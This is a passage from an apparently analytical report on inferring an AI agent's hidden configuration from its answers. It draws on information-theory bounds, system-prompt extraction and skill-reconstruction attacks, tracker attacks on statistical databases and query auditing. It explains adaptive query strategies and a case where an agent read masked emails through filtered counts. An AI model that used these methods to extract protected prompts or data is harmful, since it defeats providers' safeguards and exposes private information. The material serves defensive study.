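Information theory measures both in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so it takes 20 bits to single out one of $2^{20}$ (about a million) equally likely possibilities. The mutual information between an answer and a hidden quantity is the average number of bits that the answer reveals about the quantity.

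### The fewest answers that could be enough

Suppose the triage service has one of $K$ equally likely configurations, each a different combination of thresholds and rules. An outsider collects $N$ answers and then names a configuration, with probability $e$ of being wrong. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain after this guess. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains this limit by imagining that someone then tells the outsider the correct configuration in two steps.

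The outsider first learns whether the guess was right. This resolves at most $H_2(e)$ bits of uncertainty, where

$$H_2(e) = e\log_2\tfrac{1}{e} + (1-e)\log_2\tfrac{1}{1-e}.$$

If the guess was wrong, the outsider still has to learn which of the other $K-1$ configurations is the real one, which takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. That happens with probability $e$. If $V$ is the real configuration and $\hat V$ the guess, the remaining uncertainty is therefore

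$$H(V \mid \hat V) \le H_2(e) + e\log_2(K-1).$$

The outsider began with $\log_2 K$ bits of uncertainty, so the guess must carry at least the difference between that and the uncertainty that remains. Because $H_2(e)$ is at most 1 and $\log_2(K-1)$ is less than $\log_2 K$, the difference is at least $(1-e)\log_2 K - 1$ bits.

All of that information has to come from the answers. If no answer can reveal more than $I$ bits, $N$ answers reveal at most $NI$, which gives

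$$N \ge \frac{(1-e)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

This holds even if the outsider chooses each request after reading the earlier answers, as long as no answer at any stage can reveal more than $I$.

With $K = 2^{20}$ configurations, a 10% chance of error and two bits per answer, the formula gives $(0.9 \times 20 - 1)/2 = 8.5$, so the outsider needs at least nine answers.

Nine answers may still not be enough. If each answer is a choice among four options, it provides at most two bits. Nine such answers can form only $4^9 = 2^{18}$ different series, a quarter of the number of configurations, so the outsider would name the right configuration at most a quarter of the time. They would need a tenth answer even if every question were perfect. Ordinary answers also overlap. Ten alerts far above a cutoff all get the same verdict, so the last nine verdicts add almost no information.

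The minimum is lower for an outsider who only wants a working substitute. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality that counts a guess as correct if it is close enough to the true configuration. This version replaces $K$ with $K$ divided by the largest number of configurations that any one guess could be close enough to. If that number is 1,024 in the example above, the minimum falls from nine answers to four.

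The formula is hard to apply to a real agent because nobody knows $K$ or $I$. The public description of a skill rules out many possibilities before the first request. A single report may contain dozens of verdicts, so it could reveal far more than two bits. Tsai and colleagues prove a version of the bound for hidden skills, but they don't claim that it limits their own attack in practice. To show that, they would need to prove a maximum for how much one call can reveal.

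### Counting queries in experiments

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how many queries an attack needs when a service shows more than the model's answer. The attacks, on seven language models, tried to extract system prompts, get around safety training, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. They took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer's text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's reasoning.

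These round figures summarise all three kinds of attack, and they don't measure inference from ordinary work. The thousand queries in the system-prompt attacks asked the model outright for its instructions, and an attack counted as successful when the extracted text closely matched the original wording. A customer who sends only benign queries might need more answers or fewer.

The study's estimates of mutual information are similarly limited because they measure how much a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeded, not about the contents of the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin also judged success from the reply, so a high estimate may partly reflect an attack that often works.

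When attacks revised each query in response to earlier replies, doubling the estimated information per reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. The average slopes for the seven models on a log-log graph were between −0.97 and −1.03, where −1 is an exact inverse relationship. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more informative replies did not reliably reduce the number of queries. The two groups of attacks also used different search methods, which may explain some of the difference.

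Tsai and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary tasks. They gave Daydreaming the same series of tasks at each level of visibility. Adding traces to the final outputs raised the share of runs that completed the task from 40.0% to 56.7%. The share was slightly lower, about 54%, when Daydreaming was also shown the model, its software and a run without the skill. Extra information can't harm the best possible outsider, who could ignore it, but a real attack may use it badly.

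### A simpler formula that fails

Kaneko and Baldwin also propose a shorter bound that doesn't depend on the number of possibilities:

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/e)}{I}.$$

They present it as valid for any hidden target. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from their university, MBZUAI, describes it as a way to predict the minimum number of queries.

A single yes-or-no question shows that the bound doesn't hold in general. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the triage service escalates a certain kind of port scan, thinks both answers equally likely, and knows that the service always treats it the same way. The verdict on one such alert reveals exactly one bit and leaves no chance of error. Yet for an error probability of at most one in a thousand, the formula gives a minimum of ten answers, and that minimum grows without limit as the allowed error approaches zero.

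The mistake is in the last steps of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start correctly from Fano's inequality, by which the information in the answers must be at least the initial uncertainty, $H(T)$, minus the uncertainty that remains. They then argue that the remaining uncertainty is less than $\log_2(1/e)$. Those two statements give

$$NI \ge H(T) - \log_2(1/e),$$

but the proof concludes that $NI \ge \log_2(1/e)$, and $H(T)$ disappears. The version that Kaneko and Baldwin published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 contains the same step.

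For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the correct requirement is

$$NI \ge 1 - H_2(e).$$

The right-hand side never exceeds one bit, however small the permitted error. Scarlett and Cevher recommend this form when there are only two possibilities, because the general formula then gives a negative number.

Kaneko and Baldwin show that the shorter bound does hold when $K$ is large enough, by deriving it from the full formula. But it is then much weaker, giving a minimum of two answers instead of nine in the example with a million configurations.

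Other researchers have already used the shorter bound to compare methods in *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack that extracts private information from language models. The paper notes that an answer can reveal at most one bit about a yes-or-no target, then reports that the attack's error on GPT-5.4 fell faster than the formula allows at one bit per query. If the target was a yes-or-no fact, that result contradicts the bound.

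When answers are unreliable, the number of runs needed grows with the logarithm of $1/e$, where $e$ is the acceptable chance of error. Suppose the service gives its usual verdict on an alert 90% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, independently on each run. An outsider who sends the alert once has a 10% chance of being misled. Taking the majority verdict lowers that chance to 2.8% with three runs, 0.9% with five and 0.3% with seven, so each extra pair of runs cuts it to about a third.

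That number also depends on how much the two possible services' answers differ. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains that a measure of this difference, the Hellinger divergence, determines the number up to a constant factor. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives the formula: the logarithm of the inverse error, divided by the square of that divergence. If two versions of the triage service differ only in how often they escalate a borderline alert, an outsider may have to send many such alerts to tell them apart.

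### Choosing each task from earlier answers

A customer who reads each answer before choosing the next task sometimes needs far fewer answers. Tsai and colleagues prove this for the simplest hidden rule, a single cutoff. In the triage service, the cutoff could be the port entropy at which an alert is escalated, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the customer can send an alert with any entropy and that the service applies the rule consistently.

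An adaptive customer starts in the middle. If the service escalates an alert at 0.5, the cutoff is no higher than that, and the customer tries 0.25 next. Each verdict halves the range that could contain the cutoff. After $B$ verdicts the range has width $2^{-B}$, so its midpoint is wrong by at most

$$2^{-(B+1)}.$$

A customer who chooses all $B$ alerts in advance divides the scale into at most $B+1$ intervals, and at least one must be $1/(B+1)$ wide or wider. Every cutoff inside that interval produces the same verdicts. Whatever value the customer picks, the error could therefore be at least

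$$\frac{1}{2(B+1)}.$$

With ten alerts, the adaptive customer's estimate is off by at most 0.05% of the scale, while the other customer's could be off by 4.5% or more. The other customer, who chooses alerts in advance, would need 1,023 of them to guarantee the same accuracy.

The difference comes from how much the customer learns from each verdict. If every cutoff is equally likely, the adaptive customer always sends an alert that is equally likely to be escalated or not, so ten verdicts provide ten bits. Ten alerts chosen in advance provide at most $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits, because they can produce only 11 different series of verdicts. Once the service escalates an alert at 0.4, for example, the customer already knows it would escalate one at 0.8.

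Tsai and colleagues claim this advantage only for a single cutoff, and it doesn't extend to every kind of hidden rule. If a configuration consists of 20 independent on-off settings and each task reveals one of them, 20 tasks chosen in advance work as well as any adaptive series. Inconsistent verdicts also make the search harder, because a single misleading one can send it into the wrong half of the range. Daydreaming tests narrower ranges as it learns more about a cutoff, but it recovered almost none of the original skills' threshold rules, so it fell far short of the efficiency the theorem allows.

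### When more answers stop helping

The outsider's initial uncertainty limits how much they can learn from the answers, so the gains from further answers must eventually shrink. In an experiment, progress can also stop because the method can't use the information in the answers.

Output2prompt, the trained inverter that reconstructs prompts from many outputs, improved little with more than 64 outputs. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 256 outputs per user prompt, BLEU rose only from 56.8 to 57.7, and cosine similarity fell from 96.8 to 96.5. They had trained the inverter on 64 outputs per prompt, so it may not have learned to use more. The outputs were also repeated answers to the same prompt, so the later ones probably added little new information.

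Repeated answers can reveal more about a hidden prompt when their wording varies. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for their main results, and BLEU fell from 56.9 to 45.0 at a temperature of 1. Kaneko and Baldwin found that less random output leaked less and increased the number of queries an attack needed. Random verdicts, however, make it harder for an outsider to find a cutoff.

A single request can produce several outputs. In their experiments on system prompts, Zhang and colleagues obtained all 64 outputs with four queries, each of which produced a list of 16 short items. A limit of ten requests per customer would not have prevented this.

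Daydreaming's results also changed little when Tsai and colleagues let it make more calls to the hidden agent. The table shows how well agents performed with the skills it rebuilt under each call limit.

| Calls allowed per skill | Average calls used | Checks passed | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 74.0% | 46.7% |
| 32 | 25.0 | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| 64 | 29.6 | 76.4% | 40.0% |
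| 96 | 32.8 | 78.5% | 47.6% |
| 128 | 29.3 | 78.8% | 40.0% |

With a limit of 15 calls per skill, the attack recovered about 63% of the original skills' benefit on checks. Raising the limit eightfold increased this to about 80%, while the share of completed runs showed no clear trend. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs of the same attack.

The table gives little evidence of what a hundred further calls would reveal, because Daydreaming never made them. It sends a task only if its competing hypotheses predict different results, and it used about 30 calls per skill even when it could have used 128. The small model running the attack may have run out of useful hypotheses while there was still more to learn about the service. The low number of calls is the more worrying result for a vendor, because a security team could easily send the triage service 30 alerts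 during normal work. A limit strict enough to stop the attack would also stop ordinary customers.

New answers keep adding to a reconstruction for longer when there is more to find. For example, in the experiment on medical records that an agent's tool could access, ordinary medical questions were still turning up new records after the first 200.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tracked when systems of several agents disclosed protected values. They ran 970 conversations of up to 20 turns, each with a protected value such as an account number or a diagnosis. In the agents' messages, logs and other written output, they counted 311 first appearances of a protected value. Two thirds of these (207) occurred by turn 3, including 19 in the first turn.

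Disclosure continued more slowly after that, with 35 first disclosures between turns 3 and 10 and 69 between turns 10 and 20. The average number of different values disclosed per conversation rose by half between turns 3 and 20. Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that later turns add little, which is fair for each turn but understates how much those turns add together.

The timing of the disclosures may also reflect how they wrote the conversations. Every turn after the opening task followed a script, and some asked an agent to confirm a value. Across all the channels they monitored, 25.9% of the turns asking for confirmation led to a disclosure, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. An early burst of disclosures could therefore mean that the script asked for confirmation early.

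These were all direct disclosures. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested inference separately, using 179,098 cases in which the available text did not state the protected value. Some cases used one channel, and others combined two channels or the views of two agents. A language model judged that the value could be recovered in 550 cases, but a manual check rejected all 550.

This result does not conflict with the high rates of inference that Patil and colleagues found among cooperating agents. Patil and colleagues wrote their scenarios so that the separate facts implied the sensitive one. But an account number usually has no effect on the rest of a conversation, and an outsider can't infer it from answers that would have been the same with a different number.

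## Why did refusing revealing queries fail in statistical databases?

Every record in a statistical database changes the totals for its groups, so those totals always carry some information about it. In the 1970s, database designers tried to protect individuals by refusing queries about very small groups. Researchers soon found that a user could get the same answers by adding and subtracting totals for larger groups. This matters for AI agents because many providers also check each answer separately, without considering what earlier answers revealed.

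### The rule against small groups

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) describes a database of $n$ records, one for each person. Some fields put people into categories, such as sex or department, and others hold numbers, such as salary. A user describes a group with a formula that joins categories with "and", "or" and "not". The system returns the number of matching records, or the sum of one of their numerical fields, but never shows the records.

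The main example is an imaginary college of mathematical sciences with 12 people. Dodd is its only female professor of computer science. A user who knows this can learn her salary, $15,000, by asking for the total salary of all female professors of computer science.

The obvious remedy is to refuse any query that matches fewer than $k$ records, where $k$ is a limit that the designers choose. But very large groups are just as revealing. The 12 people earn $194,000 in total, and everyone except the female professors of computer science earns $179,000. Subtracting one total from the other gives Dodd's salary again. The system therefore has to refuse queries at both ends of the scale, and answers a query about the group $C$ only if

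$$k \le |C| \le n - k,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of records in the group. This rule is called query-set-size control. It costs almost nothing to run, because the system only has to count the matching records. In their 1983 survey, Denning and Schlörer classify it as "memoryless", which means that the system decides whether to answer without keeping any record of earlier queries.

### How a tracker gets around the rule

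Jan Schlörer had already found a way around query-set-size control in 1975. The user splits the description of a person into two parts, $A$ and $B$, and asks about two larger groups. One is everyone who fits $A$. The other, $T$, is everyone who fits $A$ but not $B$. The only people in the first group and not the second are those who fit both parts of the description, so if $q$ stands for a count or a sum,

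$$q(A \text{ and } B) = q(A) - q(T).$$

Suppose $k$ is 2, so the system answers queries about groups of 2 to 10 people. The college has five women, who earn $90,000 in total. Four of them are not professors of computer science, and those four earn $75,000. The system answers queries about both groups. The difference between the counts confirms that only one woman is a professor of computer science, and the difference between the sums, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

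The formula for $T$ is an individual tracker. If one of the two groups is too small, the user can add the same unrelated people to both, and those people cancel out in the subtraction. But the user has to know enough about a person to single them out and needs a new tracker for each person. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department would find two matches and could not tell which of them earned $15,000.

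Denning and colleagues removed the need for a new tracker each time. Their general tracker is any formula $T$ that matches at least $2k$ and at most $n - 2k$ records. The formula doesn't have to relate to the person the user is interested in.

To use it, the user first works out the total for the whole database, $Q$. The system won't give this total directly, because the query covers more than $n - k$ records, but it will answer for the people who fit $T$ and for those who don't:

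$$Q = q(T) + q(\text{not } T).$$

Now suppose that the group $C$ is too small for the system to answer. The user asks about everyone in "$C$ or $T$", and then about everyone in "$C$ or not $T$". A person outside $C$ belongs to exactly one of these groups, while a person in $C$ belongs to both. Adding the two answers therefore counts everyone once and the people in $C$ a second time:

$$q(C + T) + q(C + \text{not } T) = Q + q(C),$$

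where the plus sign inside the brackets means "or". Rearranging gives the answer that the system refused to provide:

$$q(C) = q(C + T) + q(C + \text{not } T) - Q.$$

The size limits on $T$ guarantee that the system will answer both queries. The group "$C$ or $T$" has at least $2k$ members because it contains everyone in $T$, and fewer than $n - k$ because $T$ has at most $n - 2k$ members and $C$ adds fewer than $k$. The same bounds hold for "$C$ or not $T$". If $C$ is too large instead of too small, the user applies the method to everyone outside $C$ and subtracts the result from $Q$.

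In the college, a general tracker has to match between four and eight people. "Men" matches seven, so it qualifies. The table shows the queries that reveal Dodd's salary.

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, or female professors of computer science | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female professors of computer science | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two rows give 12 people and a total salary of $194,000. From the counts, the number of female professors of computer science is $8 + 5 - 12 = 1$. From the salaries, in thousands of dollars, that person earns

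$$119 + 90 - 194 = 15.$$

Every query in the table is within the permitted range. Because Dodd is a woman, the last group is the same as the second, and the calculation simplifies to $119 - 104$. The full formula is useful when the group includes both men and women, or when the user doesn't know who is in it. The user can also use the same tracker to answer every other query the system would refuse.

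### Why stricter limits did not help

Query-set-size control might still be useful if few databases had a general tracker. Denning and colleagues prove that one exists whenever a database has at least $4k$ records and its categories divide them into at least $2k + 1$ distinguishable classes. For any $4k$ records that include at least one from each class, some combination of classes contains exactly half of them. A formula that matches those classes covers at least $2k$ records and leaves out at least $2k$, so it is by definition a general tracker.

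With $k = 2$, five classes are enough to guarantee a tracker. Some databases with fewer classes have none. For example, if eight records fall into classes of one, one, one and five, a tracker would have to match exactly four records, and no combination of classes does. But such a database is of little use to a statistician. Denning and colleagues point out that the variety that makes a database worth studying also makes it more likely to have a tracker.

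Trackers are also easy to find. According to Denning and colleagues, Schlörer found that when the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers, so a user could find one by guessing. *A Fast Procedure for Finding a Tracker in a Statistical Database* (Denning and Schlörer, 1980) gives a systematic search. As Denning's textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982) explains, the search starts with one group that is too small and another that contains everyone. It enlarges the first and shrinks the second, as in a binary search, until one is the right size. The number of queries grows at most with the logarithm of the number of classes, so a database with a million classes needs only about twice as many queries as one with a thousand. On a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

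The designers could raise $k$, but this makes the database less useful long before it makes it safe. A general tracker can exist as long as $k$ is at most a quarter of $n$, and at that limit the system already refuses about half of all possible group sizes. For larger $k$, up to a third of $n$, a user can combine two formulas into a "double tracker", which needs at most seven queries. In the college database, setting $k$ to 4 means the system answers queries only about groups of four to eight people. No general tracker exists then, but a user can combine "mathematics department" and "professors" into a double tracker and learn that Dodd gave $50 to a political campaign. Schlörer later described another type of tracker that can work when $k$ is close to half of $n$, though it is harder to use.

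Denning concludes that controls that restrict only the size of groups "are doomed to failure". Choosing a different limit would not solve the problem, because a system that gives exact totals for any group a user can describe has to give totals for pairs of groups that differ by one person. Denning and colleagues write that complete secrecy is inconsistent with exact statistics for arbitrary groups, so designers have to give up at least one.

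### Limits on overlap

Trackers use groups that share most of their members, so another possible defence is to refuse a query that overlaps too much with an earlier one. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. In their model, every query returns the sum for exactly $m$ records, which the user chooses individually, and no two queries may share more than $r$ records.

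A user who wants one person's value has to cancel out the other $m - 1$ people in a query. Each later query can include at most $r$ of them, so the user needs at least

$$1 + \frac{m - 1}{r}$$

queries. This is a real obstacle. With groups of 100 people and an overlap of at most one, the user needs at least 100 queries, while a general tracker needs only a handful. If the database has fewer than 5,050 records, no series of permitted queries can isolate anyone, provided the user doesn't already know some of the values.

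In larger databases, however, the attack is still possible. Denning's textbook gives a small case with seven records, $x_1$ to $x_7$, in groups of three that share at most one record. The user asks for five sums:

$$\begin{aligned}
q_1 &= x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \\
q_2 &= x_4 + x_5 + x_6 \\
q_3 &= x_1 + x_4 + x_7 \\
q_4 &= x_2 + x_5 + x_7 \\
q_5 &= x_3 + x_6 + x_7
\end{aligned}$$

The last three sums contain $x_7$ three times and every other record once. The first two contain every record except $x_7$ once. Therefore

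$$x_7 = \frac{q_3 + q_4 + q_5 - q_1 - q_2}{3}.$$

Dobkin and colleagues show that the same pattern works for groups of any size $m$, with $2m - 1$ queries, if the database has at least $m^2 - m + 1$ records. Groups of 100 therefore require 199 queries and at least 9,901 records. They conclude that designers can protect a database by limiting both the overlap and the number of queries.

Overlap control severely limits what a database can publish. A system that had published the total salary for everyone in the college could not publish separate totals for men and women, because both groups were included in the first total. Most research needs such comparisons, and Denning and Schlörer dismiss overlap control in their survey as having "no practical interest". The system would also have to compare each new query with every earlier one. Query auditing uses that history more precisely, taking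 all earlier answers into account when deciding whether to answer a new query.

### Agents that query databases

Some AI agents face the tracker problem in its original form because they answer questions by querying a database. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, found an example while testing a gateway they had built between an agent and its tools. The gateway inspects each tool call and removes or masks protected data before the agent sees the result. It worked very well against direct exposure. In tests with four language models, adding it to an agent with written safety rules reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. A failure meant that protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the agent completed a forbidden action.

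In one trial, the gateway masked the email addresses in a set of records, but the agent could still filter the records by address and see how many matched. It tried narrower and narrower filters and reported that two addresses contained "@partner", one contained "yara" and one contained "singh". No address appeared in the results, so the automatic check recorded no failure. Two language models judged the answer, and one classified it as disclosing protected information while the other classified it as revealing only that such information existed.

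Millstone and colleagues call this "a modern instance of the statistical-database tracker problem", but the attack was easier than a tracker. Two of the three counts covered a single record, so even the weakest query-set-size control would have blocked them. They suggest three defences, none of which they tested: less precise counts, a minimum group size, and a query budget that takes earlier queries into account. A minimum group size is the same as query-set-size control. On its own it would stop the filters in this trial, but a tracker could get around it if the tool let the agent combine filters freely.

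The data-analysis agents that Wang and colleagues tested also checked each tool call separately. The upper limit in query-set-size control would have blocked the paper's example of subtracting regional tax totals, because one of the totals left out only one taxpayer. So the agents lacked even a protection that researchers had shown to be inadequate in the 1970s. They also make the attack easier, since an agent can plan the queries and do the subtraction for a user who doesn't know what a tracker is.

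### Agents that hide their own configuration

A filter that checks each of the triage service's reports for copied text shares an important weakness with a database rule that checks the size of each group. Both are memoryless, so they take no account of what the answers reveal together. The triage service differs in that its customers don't query a database and its secret is a set of rules instead of records.

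Some newer defences do keep a history. AdvGuard, the detector described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), checks the requests within a session for patterns typical of attempts to extract a system prompt. But it examines neither the agent's answers nor the system prompt, so it cannot determine whether anything has already leaked. It would probably detect nothing in the requests of a customer who only sends security alerts for triage.

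Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), observes that every attack on a statistical database depends on the user's control over which records a query covers. Denning's remedy was to compute each answer from a random sample of those records. The customer of a triage service similarly controls which alerts the service judges, and the binary search for a cutoff depends on that control. The vendor would find this control harder to take away, because a customer who sends an alert needs a verdict on that alert, while a researcher who wants the average salary of a large group may accept an average for most of its members.

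The comparison is weaker in other respects. Trackers work because sums add up exactly, so a user can add people to a query and subtract them later. An outsider can't subtract one triage report from another to get an escalation rule. An agent may also give different answers to the same request, while the databases in these studies always returned the same exact total. An outsider therefore has no formula guaranteed to work on an agent, which fits the poor recovery of thresholds in the Daydreaming experiments.

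Exact sums are not essential to inference, however. Dobkin and colleagues also studied databases that return only the median of a group, the middle value when the numbers are in order. Medians don't add up, and the system doesn't reveal whose value the median is. Even so, a user can determine one person's exact value with at most

$$\tfrac{3}{2}(m + 1) + 2$$

queries about groups of $m$ people, where $m$ is odd. For groups of five, that is 11 queries. The method relies on comparisons: it removes one person at a time from a group and observes whether the median moves. A triage verdict is also a comparison, between an alert and a hidden cutoff, so a vendor shouldn't take much comfort from the fact that its answers are not sums.

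A second difference is that an agent accepts requests in ordinary language. A database formula matches a definite set of records, which the system can count before it decides whether to answer. A request to an agent has no such set, so the provider cannot easily calculate which hidden rules it will test or how much the answer will reveal about them. This leaves the provider with nothing as simple as $k$ to base a refusal on. The outsider is also at a disadvantage, because they don't know which rules there are to test, while a database user can see the list of categories.

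Denning and Schlörer found that a less powerful query language can leave users better informed. If users can join categories only with "and", they have fewer ways to build a tracker, so the system can safely release more statistics, and more accurate ones. Users can then add these statistics together to get totals for many other groups. The nearest equivalent among agents is a service that accepts alerts in a fixed format and returns one of a few verdicts. Its vendor has a much better chance than the provider of a general chat assistant of working out what a series of answers reveals.

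The third difference is what the system protects. A statistical database holds thousands of separate secrets, and each affects a total less as the group gets larger, so group size seemed a reasonable test of whether an answer was safe. An agent has one configuration, and all its answers depend on it. A verdict on a single alert may reveal a good deal about a cutoff, which can't be hidden in a larger group of cutoffs. However, any part of the configuration that never affects the answers can't be inferred from them, while every record in a database affects some of its totals.

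The two fields also tend to set different standards for success. Denning and colleagues count a database as compromised if a user learns anything new and confidential about a person, including what is not true of them. Learning that Baker, another of the 12 people, did not give $200 to a political campaign is a "negative compromise", even if the real amount stays secret. Daydreaming likewise makes progress by ruling out hypotheses about a skill one at a time. By this standard, any verdict that a customer could not have predicted compromises the triage service, because it rules out some of the cutoffs the vendor might have chosen.

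## Can a provider refuse the answer that completes the picture?

Unlike a rule about group size, query auditing refuses a new query only if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would let the user work out something protected. The provider of an AI agent could in principle do the same by keeping track of every report a customer has received and withholding any that would let the customer work out a hidden rule. But research on databases shows that a refusal can itself reveal the secret.

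### Sums as equations

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, showed how to audit sums in practice. An auditor can treat each answered query as a row of a table with one column per person, and enter a 1 for everyone the query included and a 0 for everyone else. A user who adds and subtracts totals is adding and subtracting these rows. The user can therefore work out one person's value exactly when some combination of the rows $r_1, \dots, r_t$ leaves a single 1 in that person's column:

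$$c_1 r_1 + c_2 r_2 + \dots + c_t r_t = (0, \dots, 0, 1, 0, \dots, 0).$$

In the imaginary college, the query about men gives a row with seven 1s. The query about "men, or female professors of computer science" gives the same row with an extra 1 for Dodd. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves only that 1. Both groups are large enough to pass a size limit, but an auditor that had already released the first total would refuse the second.

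If a new row is a combination of earlier ones, the user learns nothing new from its answer and the auditor need not store it. A database of $n$ people allows at most $n$ rows that are not combinations of one another, so the record has a maximum size. It can still be large to store and search, since a million people could require a table with a trillion entries. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* notes that Chin and Ozsoyoglu's system, Audit Expert, seemed suitable only for small databases when it checked queries as they arrived. The paper finds it efficient enough for large ones in a static mode, where the owner decides in advance which queries to permit.

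The order of queries also matters in auditing. Once the auditor has released the total for men, it must refuse the total for men and Dodd, although it could have released that total instead. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that releasing as much information as possible without exposing anyone is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

### Yes-or-no secrets

The row test assumes that a protected value could be any number. It can miss a disclosure when the values are restricted, for example to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four secret values and three answered sums:

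$$x + y + w = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1.$$

The last two equations imply that $x = y$, so the first becomes $2x + w = 1$. If the values could be any numbers, this would have infinitely many solutions, such as $x = 0.2$ and $w = 0.6$, and the row test would correctly show that nothing had leaked. But if the values are all 0 or 1, $x$ can't be 1, because $w$ would then be −1. The user can therefore work out that $x$ and $y$ are 0 and that $w$ and $z$ are 1.

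To catch this, the auditor must check whether another set of 0s and 1s would have produced the same answers. Testing one candidate set is easy, but $n$ people have $2^n$ possible sets. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved in 2003 that deciding whether sums determine any yes-or-no value is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

They also found a condition that guarantees safety and is easier to check. Suppose every person has a partner with the opposite value, and every query includes both partners or neither. Swapping the two values would leave all the answers unchanged, so nobody can tell which partner is the "yes". An auditor could refuse any query that would break this condition, though it would also refuse some harmless ones.

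Much of an agent's configuration resembles yes-or-no data. For example, the triage service either has a rule about a certain port scan or doesn't, and the same is true of applying an exception. A vendor that tested only whether a customer could solve for each rule separately could miss rules that the customer could infer from the other answers by elimination.

### When a refusal gives the answer

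Yes-or-no data creates a second difficulty, because whether a query is safe can depend on its answer. A total of 1 for two people doesn't reveal which of them is the "yes", while a total of 2 reveals both values. An auditor that checks the true answer before deciding can release the first total and withhold the second. But a user who knows how the auditor works can then learn from the refusal.

Shmatikov illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user asks for the sum of three numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The average is 5, so the largest number must be at least 5. If it were 6, the auditor could have answered, because the user would learn that one of the numbers was 6 but not which one. The answer would reveal anyone's number only if the largest were exactly 5, so the user can infer from the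 refusal that all three numbers are 5.

A refusal can also leak information that becomes useful only later. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any of them to within 1. The user asks for $d_1 + d_2$, and the auditor refuses. The user can infer that both numbers are near 0 or both are near 100, since no other sum would pin them down so closely. The auditor then releases $d_2 + d_3 = 50$. This rules out a value near 100 for $d_2$, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ must lie between 0 and 1, and $d_3$ between 49 and 50. An auditor that recorded only answered queries would miss this leak, because its record would contain just one harmless sum.

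### Refusals that a user could predict

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor should decide without looking at the answer. It may use only the new query $q_t$, the earlier queries and the earlier answers:

$$\text{decision}_t = f(q_1, \dots, q_t;\; a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The user already has everything on the right-hand side, so a user who knew the rule $f$ could predict the decision and would learn nothing from seeing it. "Simulatable" refers to this ability to reproduce the auditor's decisions without the data.

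After releasing the sum of 15, a simulatable auditor would consider every possible answer to the next query, for the maximum. One possible answer is 5, which would expose all three numbers, so the auditor would refuse whatever the real maximum was. The user would then learn nothing from the refusal, but the auditor would also refuse in the far more common cases where answering would have been safe.

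Chin and Ozsoyoglu's method for sums of unrestricted numbers already meets this standard, because the row test depends on which people a query covers and not on the totals. For yes-or-no data, an auditor that had to meet the standard and prevent every exact disclosure would have to refuse every sum, including the first, because any group might consist entirely of "yes" values. Kenthapadi and colleagues also offer a weaker, probabilistic definition of privacy, which lets answers change a user's beliefs a little but not greatly alter the probability that a value lies in some small interval.

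A later approach, described in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014), lets refusals reveal information, but calculates everything each refusal implies and adds it to the record used for later decisions. It handles mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations, but requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

### What would an auditor of agents need to know?

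All these methods depend on a precise account of what each answer implies. An auditor can treat a total as an equation and combine it with other equations. No known procedure lists everything a reader could infer from a page of ordinary prose, let alone from that page and fifty earlier ones. The problem is difficult even for databases with a formal query language. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) compares several definitions of a suspicious batch of queries and finds that they differ in what they are guaranteed to detect and in how hard they are to check.

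A provider can use a language model to judge the text instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which checks for protected information in what an agent is about to write through its tools. Its main failure was missing sensitive values that the agent had reworded or embedded in longer sentences. It also blocked some harmless text that named a protected record without revealing its contents. The paper warns that a check that examines each message alone could miss a fact divided among several, a gap that auditing is meant to close.

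The list of sensitive combinations that helped GPT-5 in the experiments on cooperating agents comes closer to auditing, but someone has to write such a list. A triage vendor would struggle to do so, because almost every verdict reveals something about the vendor's rules.

An auditor is more realistic when an agent queries a database, because it can sit between the two and examine the formal queries. This would protect the records but not the agent's instructions.

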